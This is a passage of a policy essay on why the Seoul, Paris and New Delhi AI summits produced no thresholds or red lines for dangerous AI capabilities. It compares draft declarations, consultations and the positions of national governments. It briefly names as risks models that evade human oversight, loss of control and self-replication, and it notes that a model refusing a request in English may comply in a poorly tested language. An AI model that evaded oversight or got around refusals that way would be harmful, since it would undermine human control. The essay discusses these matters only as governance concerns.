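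The obvious explanation is self-interest, because the company that judges whether a model has crossed a threshold also earns money from releasing it if it has not. As a launch approaches, even executives who take safety seriously can be tempted to conclude that the evidence is ambiguous and the threshold needs refining. OpenAI resisted that temptation with Astra, but a system that depends on every leading company resisting it every time is fragile. The limits also differ so much between companies that a model one would hold back might be acceptable to another.

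The companies increasingly make a version of this argument themselves. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three set a similar condition, that several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on verifiable terms. None offered to pause first, and they did not define what would trigger a pause or who would judge whether to start one. At the Seoul summit, governments had left those decisions to the companies.

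## Paris: why the promised thresholds did not appear

The Seoul ministers wanted proposals on thresholds ready before the next summit, which France held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. France had helped to set this deadline by signing the ministers' statement, but the deadline passed without any proposals. Although several groups had offered the French organisers ideas for thresholds, the statement that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission endorsed in Paris does not mention thresholds.

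### What outsiders proposed

Bengüsu Özcan's plan for interim thresholds, which CFG published, was the most developed. It also suggested who could lead the work, whereas the ministers at Seoul had put nobody in charge. The new safety institutes and the companies would share a research agenda on thresholds, and a body such as the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, could chair the work. A working group like the one behind the international scientific report would write the definitions. A permanent body could eventually take over from the summits. Developers would also benefit, because a country could admit a model without further checks if another country with adequate laws had already judged it low-risk. Özcan presented the plan as the kind of "concrete actions" that Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had said she wanted.

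In *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged the French hosts to codify all five of the Beijing red lines, and to collect and publish companies' safety frameworks well before the summit. But it gave the red lines only one of eight bullet points, with no wording that governments could adopt and no plan for enforcement, so French officials would have had to work out both themselves. The institute published these final recommendations on 6 February, a week after the date on a nearly final draft of the summit statement, though it had sent the hosts an interim version in November.

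The summit also had an official consultation. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, ran it with the French Digital Council, the participation platform Make.org and institutes at two Paris universities. More than 10,000 citizens took part. The Future Society separately consulted over 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents, and asked them in some detail how governments could put their ideas into practice.

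The organisers reported strong support for "clear thresholds for oversight" and for a report card on whether companies keep their commitments. The request for thresholds is fairly mild as worded, because a threshold that triggered only an audit would satisfy it.

Civil society groups took a firmer position after the summit. For *10 AI Governance Priorities*, Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues (2025) built on the consultation with a workshop in Paris on the summit's second day, then asked 44 research institutes, think tanks and advocacy groups to rank ten measures. A first place earned ten points, a second place nine, and so on. Legally binding red lines came first with an average of 7.25. Independent audits, with penalties for companies that break their promises, came second with 6.52, and regular summits came last with 3.16.

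The sample is small, and the winning option would prohibit "high-risk or uncontrollable AI systems incompatible with human rights obligations". That wording is broad enough to cover both the prohibitions Amnesty wanted and those the Beijing scientists wanted.

### From monitoring to noting

An early draft of the statement promised to follow up on the previous summits. Governments would have "committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul, according to Hersey (2025) in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, an article for the news service MLex. In the final text they merely "note" those commitments, the same verb leaders had used in Seoul. The drafters also dropped a reference to the work of the international network of AI safety institutes.

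The lack of monitoring was a loss for anyone who hoped, as Dennis and colleagues did, that each summit would check the promises made at the last one. Monitoring might have embarrassed companies such as Mistral, which had not published a safety framework. But it would have covered only what companies had promised, and would not have produced a threshold set by governments.

The drafters weakened this sentence at least eleven days before the summit opened. The draft that Transformer obtained, dated 30 January, already used "note". The final text on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada is almost identical to that draft, but it fills in the number of countries taking part, spells out an abbreviation and changes the format of a date.

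The statement contains the word "safety" four times and "safe" twice. Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India counted six references to safety, which is correct if both words count, but Fortune reported that the statement did not mention safety.

Only one of those references, however, treats safety as a subject for future work. It is in a list of questions for "a global reflection" that also includes gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection. The other three uses of "safety" are in the name of the Bletchley summit, in praise for the first two summits' cooperation, and in "Trust and Safety", a phrase online platforms use for content moderation, which appears in a paragraph that goes on to discuss information integrity. Both uses of "safe" are in lists of desirable qualities, alongside "open", "inclusive" and "ethical".

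The Paris statement uses the word "risks" only once, in reference to information integrity. It does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. On the scale of receptiveness, it therefore falls short even of "hazard named", a step the Seoul ministers had passed nine months earlier.

### Safety at the side events

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped compare the companies' first safety policies in 2023, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers relegated discussion of the *International AI Safety Report*, published the month before the summit, to a back room. Companies and other participants presented safety frameworks at hastily arranged events in hotels around the city. In the statement, governments did not mention the report, but they promised to set up a scientific panel at the UN.

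Hersey added that Fu Ying, the former Chinese vice foreign minister, had disparaged the report. At an event the day before the summit, she told Yoshua Bengio that it was "very, very long" and that she had read only the first 100 pages of a 400-page Chinese translation. Her remark is poor evidence of Chinese hostility, because she had signed the Beijing red lines the year before and signed the call for verifiable ones in Shanghai five months later. She was probably just complaining about the length.

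The British AI Security Institute and the OECD organised the most direct discussion of thresholds, which was also a side session. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants included people from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta, SaferAI and the EU's AI Office.

Participants disagreed about how much the risk thresholds used in older industries can guide those for AI. American aviation rules, for example, limit the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Some participants doubted that anyone could set a similar limit for frontier AI, because the models are new and keep changing, there are few past incidents to learn from, and people use the same model for many purposes. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

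Several participants raised the more technical problem that the aviation figure limits risk, while AI companies mostly limit capability, such as how well a model can guide somebody through a laboratory procedure. To convert between the two, an analyst has to estimate how many people would misuse the model and how much it would improve their chances of success.

In an invented example, 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and a model raises each person's chance of success from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. The expected rate of attacks rises from one every 1,000 years to one every 100. If 1,000 people a year try, the expected rate with the same model is one every ten years. Two analysts who accept the same limit on risk could therefore set very different limits on capability because they disagree about how many people would try.

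Participants found it easier to agree on what to measure. Developers' frameworks mostly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and the session's organisers called this "an emerging consensus". There were still warnings against groupthink, and against holding every danger to the same standard, since cybercrime is well documented and the risks from autonomous systems are newer. Participants acknowledged that deciding how safe is safe enough depends on values, and they wanted the public and civil society groups to help decide.

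The organisers' list of open questions included what should happen when a model crosses a threshold. The response is half of what defines a threshold, so even this well-informed group was some way from a proposal that ministers could have adopted. The organisers wrote that the discussions in Paris had "started this urgent process", but the Seoul ministers had wanted proposals to be ready by then.

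### Opportunity on the main stage

In the main hall, speakers talked mostly about growth. Axios's *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) reported a consistent message that the opportunities now far outweighed the threats. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the biggest risk could be "missing out".

Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced €50 billion to add to the €150 billion that European companies and investors had pledged, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. CSIS also reported that companies that had signed the Seoul commitments used their time on stage to show new products. According to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), EU leaders made clear that their focus was now competition, not safety.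 Within hours of von der Leyen's speech, the Commission said it was dropping a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI.

Bouverot's "science fiction" remark, the best-known expression of the French attitude, was milder than a dismissal of catastrophic risk. In an interview before the summit, she said that the Bletchley meeting had taken place at the height of excitement about tools like ChatGPT, when there was "a bit of a science fiction moment". Her comment that there was "no evidence of that risk today" was about the possibility of a system escaping human control. She did not apply it to chemical and biological weapons, the danger that the Seoul ministers had described in most detail. Campos and Touzet noted in their commentary for RUSI that the organisers were blunter in the hall, where banners promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

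On the second day, JD Vance told the other leaders that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. His speech showed the new American government's position but came too late to affect the statement.

### Two refusals

The British government agreed with much of the statement but complained that the text lacked clarity on global governance and did not go far enough on national security. It denied following the American lead and pointed out that it had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

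Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to identify anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. That is fair, although the government was complaining mainly about what the statement lacked. Campos and Touzet thought the refusal could be a sign that Britain would defend the legacy of Bletchley. If so, the government missed an obvious chance to say so in its published explanation, which did not mention the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul to work on.

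The *Law Gazette* reported that the American government declined to say why it had not signed the declaration. *The Times* reported, in *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, that the government had pushed to remove language about inclusive and sustainable AI. Torchio (2025) wrote in *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre, that the American delegation objected to references to existential risk, environmental impact and a role for the UN.

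If those reports are right, the Americans got very little of what they wanted. Governments kept "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title, devoted a paragraph to AI and energy, and mentioned the UN several times. Of the things the Americans reportedly objected to, only existential risk is missing from the final text, and it was already missing from the 30 January draft.

Before the summit, Dennis and colleagues proposed judging it by three results: a clear future for the series, renewed engagement from the United States and China, and accountability for earlier promises. India agreed to host the next summit, although some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for the series to end. China signed the statement after staying out of the one in Seoul, and the United States at least sent its vice-president, but the summit failed to provide accountability for earlier promises.

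### Four explanations and the order of events

People have blamed the missing thresholds on France's choice of agenda, the change of government in Washington, commercial rivalry and the poor state of the science. All four played some part, but the dates fit some of these explanations better than others.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2024 | Ministers in Seoul set the ambition of having proposals on thresholds before the Paris summit |
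| June 2024 | Working groups for the Paris summit start on five themes |
| 19 July 2024 | Bouverot explains why the French have taken "safety" out of the summit's name |
| August to October 2024 | Researchers survey experts on thresholds for the OECD |
| 5 November 2024 | Donald Trump wins the American election |
| 26 November 2024 | France's list of three main deliverables goes to EU governments |
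| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office |
| 30 January 2025 | Date of the leaked draft, in which governments only "note" earlier commitments |
| 10 and 11 February 2025 | The summit meets; the United States and Britain refuse to sign |

The French agenda best explains why the thresholds did not appear. Macron was already using the slogan of science, solutions and standards in May 2024, around the time of the Seoul summit. In July, Bouverot told the Washington AI Network (2024), in a podcast interview, that a focus on safety tends to keep people from being "on the front foot". She did not think a summit about "red teaming or frontier models" would mean much to ordinary citizens, and preferred to talk about detecting cancer, improving education and slowing climate change. By "concrete actions", a phrase Özcan had borrowed for a very different purpose, she chiefly meant giving countries without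 an AI industry access to computing power, data and training.

The five themes were public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. More than 800 people joined the working groups, according to the French foreign ministry. The note that the Council of the EU circulated on 26 November lists three main deliverables: a platform to help countries build their AI capacity, measures to make AI more sustainable, and a clearer and more inclusive system of global governance. France also planned standards for identifying AI-generated content, using AI at work and monitoring its environmental impact, but the note does not mention thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

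The note is dated three weeks after the American election, so it does not prove that France had settled all three deliverables before the election. But the five themes dated from June, and Bouverot called public interest AI the main deliverable in July.

The working group on governance was the natural place to discuss thresholds. Its co-chairs were Abhishek Singh of India's IT ministry and Henri Verdier, the French ambassador for digital affairs. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* reports that 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups spent seven months mapping the subjects that AI governance should cover and the initiatives that already existed. It describes their discussion of how different countries' standards and policies might fit together as "inconclusive". The group also decided not to publish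 its review of existing initiatives, because it could not check what each organisation had reported about its own work.

France's decision to hold a much bigger summit also made agreement on limits less likely. CSIS noted that Bletchley was capped at 100 people, while Paris had more than 1,000 from over 100 countries, which made consensus much harder.

Campos and Touzet were therefore largely right to blame the organisers, but the original French agenda does not explain every omission. Bouverot said in July that the summit should "take stock of what has been agreed" and that work on testing should continue, with the safety institutes involved. The monitoring promise in the early draft fits that plan, but the drafters had dropped it by 30 January. The American election is an obvious possible reason.

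Alanoca and Okolo describe the Paris summit as defined by the turbulence of Trump's first 100 days. The leaked draft is dated only ten days after the new government took office, but French officials could have guessed that government's views well before then. They may have dropped the language on monitoring and safety institutes in the hope of an American signature. Yet they kept the language on inclusion, the environment and the UN, which Washington reportedly disliked more. Officials willing to lose the American signature over those subjects could also have kept a sentence about monitoring if they had cared about it as much.

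The election explains even less about the thresholds. Officials would have had to work on them in the summer and autumn of 2024, when Joe Biden was still president and the United States supported the Seoul plan. Trump's government would probably have rejected a finished proposal from France, as it rejected the Paris statement. The 58 countries that signed the statement could still have adopted thresholds, although these would have been worth much less without the country where most of the leading developers are based.

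Commercial rivalry helped to shape the French agenda. In July, Bouverot was already planning a day for start-ups, large companies and investors, and she praised the annual event at Versailles where France courts foreign businesses. France also had its own developer, Mistral, to promote, and both the government and the company had lobbied for softer rules in the EU's AI Act. *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, by the AI forecaster Peter Wildeford, concludes that the summit's main outcome was a successful fundraising campaign for French AI.

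The AI race explains the tone of the speeches better than it explains the summit's programme. France had already chosen its themes when the race became much more intense in January 2025, as OpenAI announced its $500 billion Stargate project and the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised its Western competitors. Several of the themes, such as the observatories to study AI's effects on jobs and the support for poorer countries, also had little to offer French industry.

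The most charitable explanation is that the science could not yet support thresholds, and it has some merit. After Seoul, researchers at Oxford University and GovAI worked with the OECD on a survey of 166 experts and a public consultation about thresholds. They presented preliminary results to an expert group in November 2024, according to the OECD (2025). *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which reported the full results the following August, still described it as unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how anyone should set them. Government officials could not have taken a number for Paris from this work.

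The ministers in Seoul had asked for proposals to consider, though, not a number. Özcan had shown how governments could start with thresholds described in words and let experts refine them. Even if governments thought that was premature, they could have written one sentence saying that the work was unfinished, setting a new deadline and asking the OECD to continue it.

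## New Delhi: a declaration that more states signed and that set no limits

In September 2025, seven months after the Paris summit, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) during the UN General Assembly. It asked governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines by a new deadline, the end of 2026. The lines were to be clear, verifiable and strongly enforced, so that every developer of advanced AI would face the same rules. Two non-profits run the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, which had consulted experts before the Paris summit.

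More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Yao, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang, Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, the former head of the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company, although it had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. A company gives up very little by asking governments to set limits. The eleven heads of state and ministers whom the organisers count among the signatories have all left office.

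The organisers did not ask for any particular red lines and left the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. Their examples include limits on mass surveillance and on weapons that kill without human control, which would appeal to human rights groups, and limits on self-replication and help with weapons of mass destruction. Some of these are looser than the Beijing lines. The example on weapons of mass destruction forbids deploying a dangerous system, whereas the scientists in Beijing did not want such a system to exist. The example on cyberattacks forbids "uncontrolled release", so a developer could build a model capable of serious attacks and keep it behind strict access controls.

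The organisers hoped that the UN's new scientific panel on AI would publish a brief before the New Delhi summit on which red lines were clear and verifiable. At the summit, states could endorse some initial lines by turning the companies' Seoul pledges into shared thresholds, which they could later write into national regulation and public procurement. By the end of the year, a UN resolution or a group of willing states would allow treaty negotiations to begin.

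The first step had not happened when the summit closed. The UN had confirmed the panel's 40 members, but the panel had not started work, according to an AFP report carried by Free Malaysia Today. Some of the campaign's allies also doubted that a treaty was realistic. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines at a closed meeting in London, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. They thought summits were promising places to launch "issue-specific red lines". But they broadly agreed that the most workable route was to put limits into procurement rules, financing terms and existing laws, because governments would probably avoid binding international constraints. They also recognized that some lines would be hard to draw. For example, any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary because AI systems already help to train other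 AI systems.

### Red lines at the venue but not on the agenda

India prepared the summit through seven working groups, one for each of its themes, which it called chakras. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, objected beforehand that safety was only one of the seven themes, although the other six depended on it. The group on "Safe and Trusted AI" was the obvious place to discuss red lines. Its chair, Balaraman Ravindran, had co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. In the interview he published with Singh, he recalled that the three never disagreed about what the group should deliver and agreed from the first day that regulation should not stifle the adoption of AI. He did not mention red lines or thresholds in the interview.

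As part of the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute held a panel at the venue on 18 February about how governments might agree to enforce red lines. IT for Change's *Panel Discussion Towards a Multilateral Agreement on Enforcing Red Lines* reports that governments and experts took part. AI Safety Connect, which organises meetings on frontier AI alongside the summits, ran a workshop based on the Global Call, where the campaign's two lead organisers spoke. Asianet Newsable reported that Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, complained that "the word safety keeps missing from the title" of the summits.

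Ministers joined the discussion on 20 February, at the closing session of a series called International AI Safety Coordination. According to the invitation, AI Safety Connect's *International AI Safety Coordination*, the session lasted an hour in a hall that seated 200. NeGD, the Indian government's digital services agency, later published an account of the session, *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, with a disclaimer that the views were not necessarily its own.

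Mathias Cormann, the secretary-general of the OECD, came closest to endorsing a limit. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), he said that "occasionally we should actually pause" to test and audit systems and share information. He did not say what should trigger a pause or who could order one. His priority was for companies to report failures and near misses. He thought an international centre could eventually pass warnings between governments and developers without exposing companies to penalties for reporting in good faith.

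Josephine Teo, the Singaporean minister who had chaired the Bletchley roundtable on a possible pause, used an airport expansion to explain why thresholds take so long to set. When Singapore expanded its airport, officials had to decide how much distance to leave between an A380 taking off and the next aircraft. A minister could not guess the answer, so engineers had to do research, run tests and simulations, and check that the distance was still safe in a tropical thunderstorm. Airlines also needed it to be compatible with other countries' rules. The Seoul ministers had wanted similar thresholds for AI, and two years later Teo was still describing this as work that governments had to do.

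Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, was more concerned with enforcement. He said standards and laws would only be "strong on paper" without an agency able to apply them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute and an early investor in Anthropic, wanted companies to slow down. He had backed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public supported it.

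The moderator asked the panel for priorities for the next twelve months. Teo wanted an updated list of research priorities and better testing tools, Gobind wanted lasting institutions, and Cormann thought governments had to catch up on every front at once. All of these would be needed for a threshold, but neither minister offered to propose a threshold.

### What governments wrote about security

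The version of the declaration on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs has a section for each chakra. In most of them, governments praise a goal and then "take note of" an initiative that supports it. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. The terms "safety", "risk", "harm", "threat" and "human rights" do not occur, so neither the Beijing scientists nor Amnesty had much to welcome.

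The section "Secure and Trusted AI" comes closest to the subject of red lines. In it, governments wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They recognised the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". In Seoul, companies were to set thresholds for intolerable risk while governments worked on thresholds for severe risk. In New Delhi, governments endorsed voluntary measures by companies but did not mention their own work on thresholds.

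| Subject | Ministers in Seoul, May 2024 | Governments in New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Help for non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | "Potential security aspects" |
| Testing | "Promoting credible external evaluations" | A voluntary library of tests and tools |
| Role of companies | Help governments to identify thresholds | "Industry-led voluntary measures" |
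| Next step | Proposals on thresholds before the following summit | "Continued cooperation" |

Like the Paris statement, the declaration falls short of "hazard named" on the scale of receptiveness. It does not mention misinformation, surveillance or new pathogens, although AFP reported that it struck a cautious tone on a range of dangers including these.

Yoshua Bengio presented the second *International AI Safety Report* in New Delhi. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the report discusses thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises a particular response if a model passes a particular test. The declaration does not mention the report.

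### How the word "safety" disappeared

The draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February, nine days before the leaders met, already contained the final section on security word for word. MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026), which reported during the summit on a draft then before the EU, quoted phrases that also match the final text.

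The Council called its draft "revised" in the cover note, so at least one earlier version must have existed, but none appears to be public. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether any government asked unsuccessfully for a passage on dangerous capabilities.

Two name changes suggest that somebody deliberately avoided the word "safety". The working group on "Safe and Trusted AI" became a section on "Secure and Trusted AI". The group had also proposed an "AI Safety Commons", according to Singh and colleagues at Carnegie India, and governments endorsed a "Trusted AI Commons". Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from the names of their testing institutes in 2025, so an Indian official who wanted their signatures had a good reason to do the same. This evidence is circumstantial, and no Indian official is known to have confirmed the motive. Ravindran's explanation was that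 trust is broader than safety because people must also believe that a system is safe, which would explain adding "trusted" but not removing "safe".

The Trusted AI Commons is useful but modest. It is meant to be an open collection of tests, benchmarks, auditing tools and methods for "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). CPPR's *India AI Summit*, from an Indian think tank, calls it the working group's most substantive result. A government without its own testing institute could use the collection to examine a model in local conditions. But Ravindran said the project had not received enough money to develop new tests, so for now it will gather existing ones. A government that used it to measure how well a model guides somebody through a laboratory procedure would also still have to decide what score was too high.

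The guidance note lists issues that a national AI policy should cover, including regulation and access to computing power. Twenty-two countries endorsed it, compared with 90 for the declaration. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for wider access to AI resources, drew support from 25 countries and international organisations. Some governments may be missing only because they did not take part in the groups that wrote these documents, but the pattern fits Ravindran's view that countries drop out as a text becomes more specific. Both documents are far less demanding than a red line.

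### Two company promises that are not about thresholds

Companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul and the similarly named Frontier AI Impact Commitments in New Delhi. Fortune introduced the New Delhi promises under the heading "A pair of safety commitments", which overstates how much they concern safety.

Thirteen companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian developer Sarvam AI. They promised to publish anonymous, aggregated information about how people use their systems. According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, this is meant to give policymakers evidence about jobs, skills and productivity. The companies also promised to improve how they test models in under-represented languages and cultural settings. Neither promise requires a company to define a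 dangerous capability, set a threshold or hold back a model.

The organisers also did not use the occasion to follow up on Seoul. Perrigo (2026) observed in the TIME article *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that the New Delhi commitments made no overt mention of earlier summits' efforts to address AI risks. Several of the companies that had signed in Seoul still had no published safety framework, and the hosts could easily have asked about this.

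The promises have some value. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the promise on languages the first of its kind and credits it to years of research and advocacy. That promise could also help with the dangers that worried the Beijing scientists, since a model that refuses a harmful request in English may comply when the request is in a language its developer has hardly tested. Ravindran defended the promise on usage by arguing that governments cannot make policy about things they do not measure, and he counts the loss of human judgement in some jobs as a safety issue.

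He also said that two companies, which he did not name, declined to sign. Their reasons are unknown, but if some companies rejected promises that the organisers had deliberately kept light, it would have been much harder to get companies to promise to respect limits set by governments.

Stuart Russell told Fortune that he hoped these promises would start a process that led to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome.

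### Ninety countries, including the United States and China

The foreign ministry lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency. Most press figures are lower because reporters wrote before the last governments joined. Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD, which seems to count the two organisations twice. By comparison, 28 countries endorsed the Bletchley declaration and 58 endorsed the Paris statement.

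New Delhi was the first summit since Bletchley to produce a text that both the United States and China endorsed. Britain also signed, after refusing to in Paris. So did Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel, but governments that hostile to one another are unlikely to agree on anything demanding.

The list of signatories is a poor guide to how involved each government was. China signed, though it was "all but absent" from the summit, according to Perrigo, because the event fell in the week of the Chinese New Year. Malaysia sent a minister who spoke about enforcing AI rules, but it is not on the list. The Indian government said it had delayed the declaration by a day to maximise the number of signatories, AFP reported. India evidently gained the extra countries by waiting, since the wording hardly changed after 10 February.

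The American signature attracted the most attention, because the head of the American delegation, White House science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios, had just told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that rules for AI should be local because they must fit the needs of particular people. He said that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also said that international bodies spread fear, and he worried that governments would neglect AI as they had neglected nuclear power for decades. He was pleased that the summits had moved from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but suspected that the change was mostly cosmetic.

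Expensive rules can indeed favour large companies, as the Oxford academics had said after Paris. But a red line on biological weapons would apply to a handful of frontier developers, and it would not stop an Indian hospital from using AI to read X-rays. It would not need a world bureaucracy either, since national regulators could apply a common standard, as Bengüsu Özcan had proposed for Paris. Kratsios's reasoning is strongest against broad international regulation of AI, which very few of the people asking for red lines had proposed.

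The American government could sign the declaration without changing its position, so its signature is weak evidence that Washington is open to voluntary cooperation, though Brookings may be right that it is. The text leaves out most of what the Americans had reportedly objected to in Paris. It does not contain the words "inclusive" or "sustainable", and it does not mention existential risk or the UN. Governments did acknowledge AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources, but only as a reason to make systems more efficient. They also promised to respect national sovereignty, which is consistent with Kratsios's views.

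India had other reasons to be accommodating. On the day of Kratsios's speech, the two governments signed a separate declaration favouring an approach to AI that is "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains.

The British signature is harder to understand. In Paris, Britain had wanted more on national security. The New Delhi declaration uses the word "security", but it is vaguer than the Seoul statement on every danger Britain had helped to describe in Seoul.

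American opposition does not fully explain why governments left every specific danger out of the declaration. Singh and colleagues point out that the renamed American and British institutes still test models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats. So a sentence acknowledging that AI could help someone make a biological weapon would have described a danger the American government was already studying. The government might still have rejected such a sentence, given how much Kratsios disliked talk of risk in international meetings, but there is no public sign that anyone asked it to accept one.

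### India's case, and the reply

India argued that concentration was the more pressing problem. In its official rationale, published by the Embassy of India, Kathmandu, the government said that the concentration of AI holds back poorer countries by limiting the development of systems suited to other cultures and languages. It also acknowledged that AI was disrupting employment, worsening existing biases and using more energy. It wanted governments to move from "aspirational frameworks" to measurable results.

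The hosts also admitted far more people than Bletchley, which had admitted about 100. Carnegie India puts attendance in New Delhi at roughly 600,000, and Brookings puts it at 300,000. S. Krishnan, the senior official at the IT ministry, called this a deliberate effort to democratise the event. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, told TIME that no credible summit in the West would have had the tagline "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and that she liked hearing people discuss welfare and flourishing as serious subjects.

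This is a good case for a development agenda, and it is fair to say that the earlier summits had neglected most of the world. But it does not explain why governments could not also have included a paragraph on biological weapons. An engineered pathogen would spread to countries with no AI industry, and those with weak health systems would probably suffer most. Teo made a related point at the ministers' session, saying that small states rely on technology built elsewhere, under rules they do not always get to set. A shared threshold would give such countries some influence over those rules.

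Others doubted that the summit had served even its own agenda. Brookings described it as more of a trade show than a policy conference. Amba Kak of AI Now told AFP that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises". Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, told TIME that she was still waiting for discussions about lost jobs, power infrastructure and the effect on artists.

Fortune noted that the United States and China together control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and that the declaration sidestepped this. On access to computing power, governments only "take note of" the voluntary Charter. Kratsios offered developing countries loans and volunteers to help them adopt American technology, but through an export programme that was not part of the agreement. The declaration did not call for the two countries with the most advanced AI to limit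 their models or share the computing power behind them.

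## Whether the summit format or the politics is the obstacle, and what Geneva could change

Governments have now held four summits without defining a threshold for any dangerous AI capability. If the summit format is the obstacle, people who want such thresholds should press Switzerland, the next host, to change it. If the major powers do not want limits, even a better-run summit will produce a vague text, and campaigners should focus on persuading the US and Chinese governments.

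### The case against the format

Each host sets its own agenda, so South Korea and Britain had to leave the plan for shared thresholds to France, which was already preparing a different sort of meeting. Any work governments start in Geneva will soon face the same problem, because the United Arab Emirates is set to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

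Hosts also have other goals, such as investment for France and signatures for India. Switzerland's communications office, BAKOM, wrote in June 2025 that a summit would let the country help shape international governance and strengthen its position as a "research and innovation hub". In a paper on the summit the following May, BAKOM (2026) argued that a working system of international AI governance would also serve Swiss economic interests. *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva*, from the business association digitalswitzerland, calls for the country to become a "trustworthy hub for AI investments". These aims are legitimate, but they give a host little reason to push for a limit that might annoy the companies it hopes to attract.

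Nobody is responsible for checking promises between summits. When the deadline for the companies' safety frameworks passed in February 2025, no summit body existed to ask companies why they had not fully met the Seoul commitments. The assessment came instead from a civil society tracker, which found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to ITU.

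The meetings have also grown, from about 30 delegations at Bletchley to more than 100 in Paris, and a larger group has more potential objectors. If each government independently had a 2 per cent chance of rejecting a sentence that sets a limit, the chance that all 28 governments in a group would accept it would be 0.98^28, or about 57 per cent. With 90 governments, it would be about 16 per cent. Real governments influence one another, and one that dislikes a text can decline to endorse it, as China did in Seoul. But a host that wants many endorsers will usually delete the sentence before that happens.

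The voluntary status of the texts is a weaker explanation. The Basel Committee, in which banking supervisors agree common standards, has no legal power over its members either. In 1988 they still agreed that large international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, and national authorities then made the figure binding. Andrey (2026), a Green member of the Swiss parliament, proposed in *Parldigi direkt* that Geneva could do for AI what Basel has done for banking, but did not discuss why Basel worked. The committee had three advantages that the summits lack: it began with about a dozen rich countries, it had a permanent secretariat, and it consisted of the officials who would apply the rules at home.

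### The case for blaming politics

The Seoul summit already had all of these weaknesses except the size of the meetings. It had a new host and no secretariat, and its texts were voluntary. Even so, ministers from 27 countries described how an AI model might help somebody make a biological weapon, and planned to work out when that help would become a severe risk. The American government then in office supported the plan. The next administration sent Michael Kratsios to New Delhi to reject global governance of AI altogether.

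The timing complicates this account, because France had chosen the themes for Paris months before the American election. That was also a political choice, but one government's choice was enough to end work that 26 other countries had agreed to. The summit format made the plan fragile, and political decisions in Paris and then Washington damaged it.

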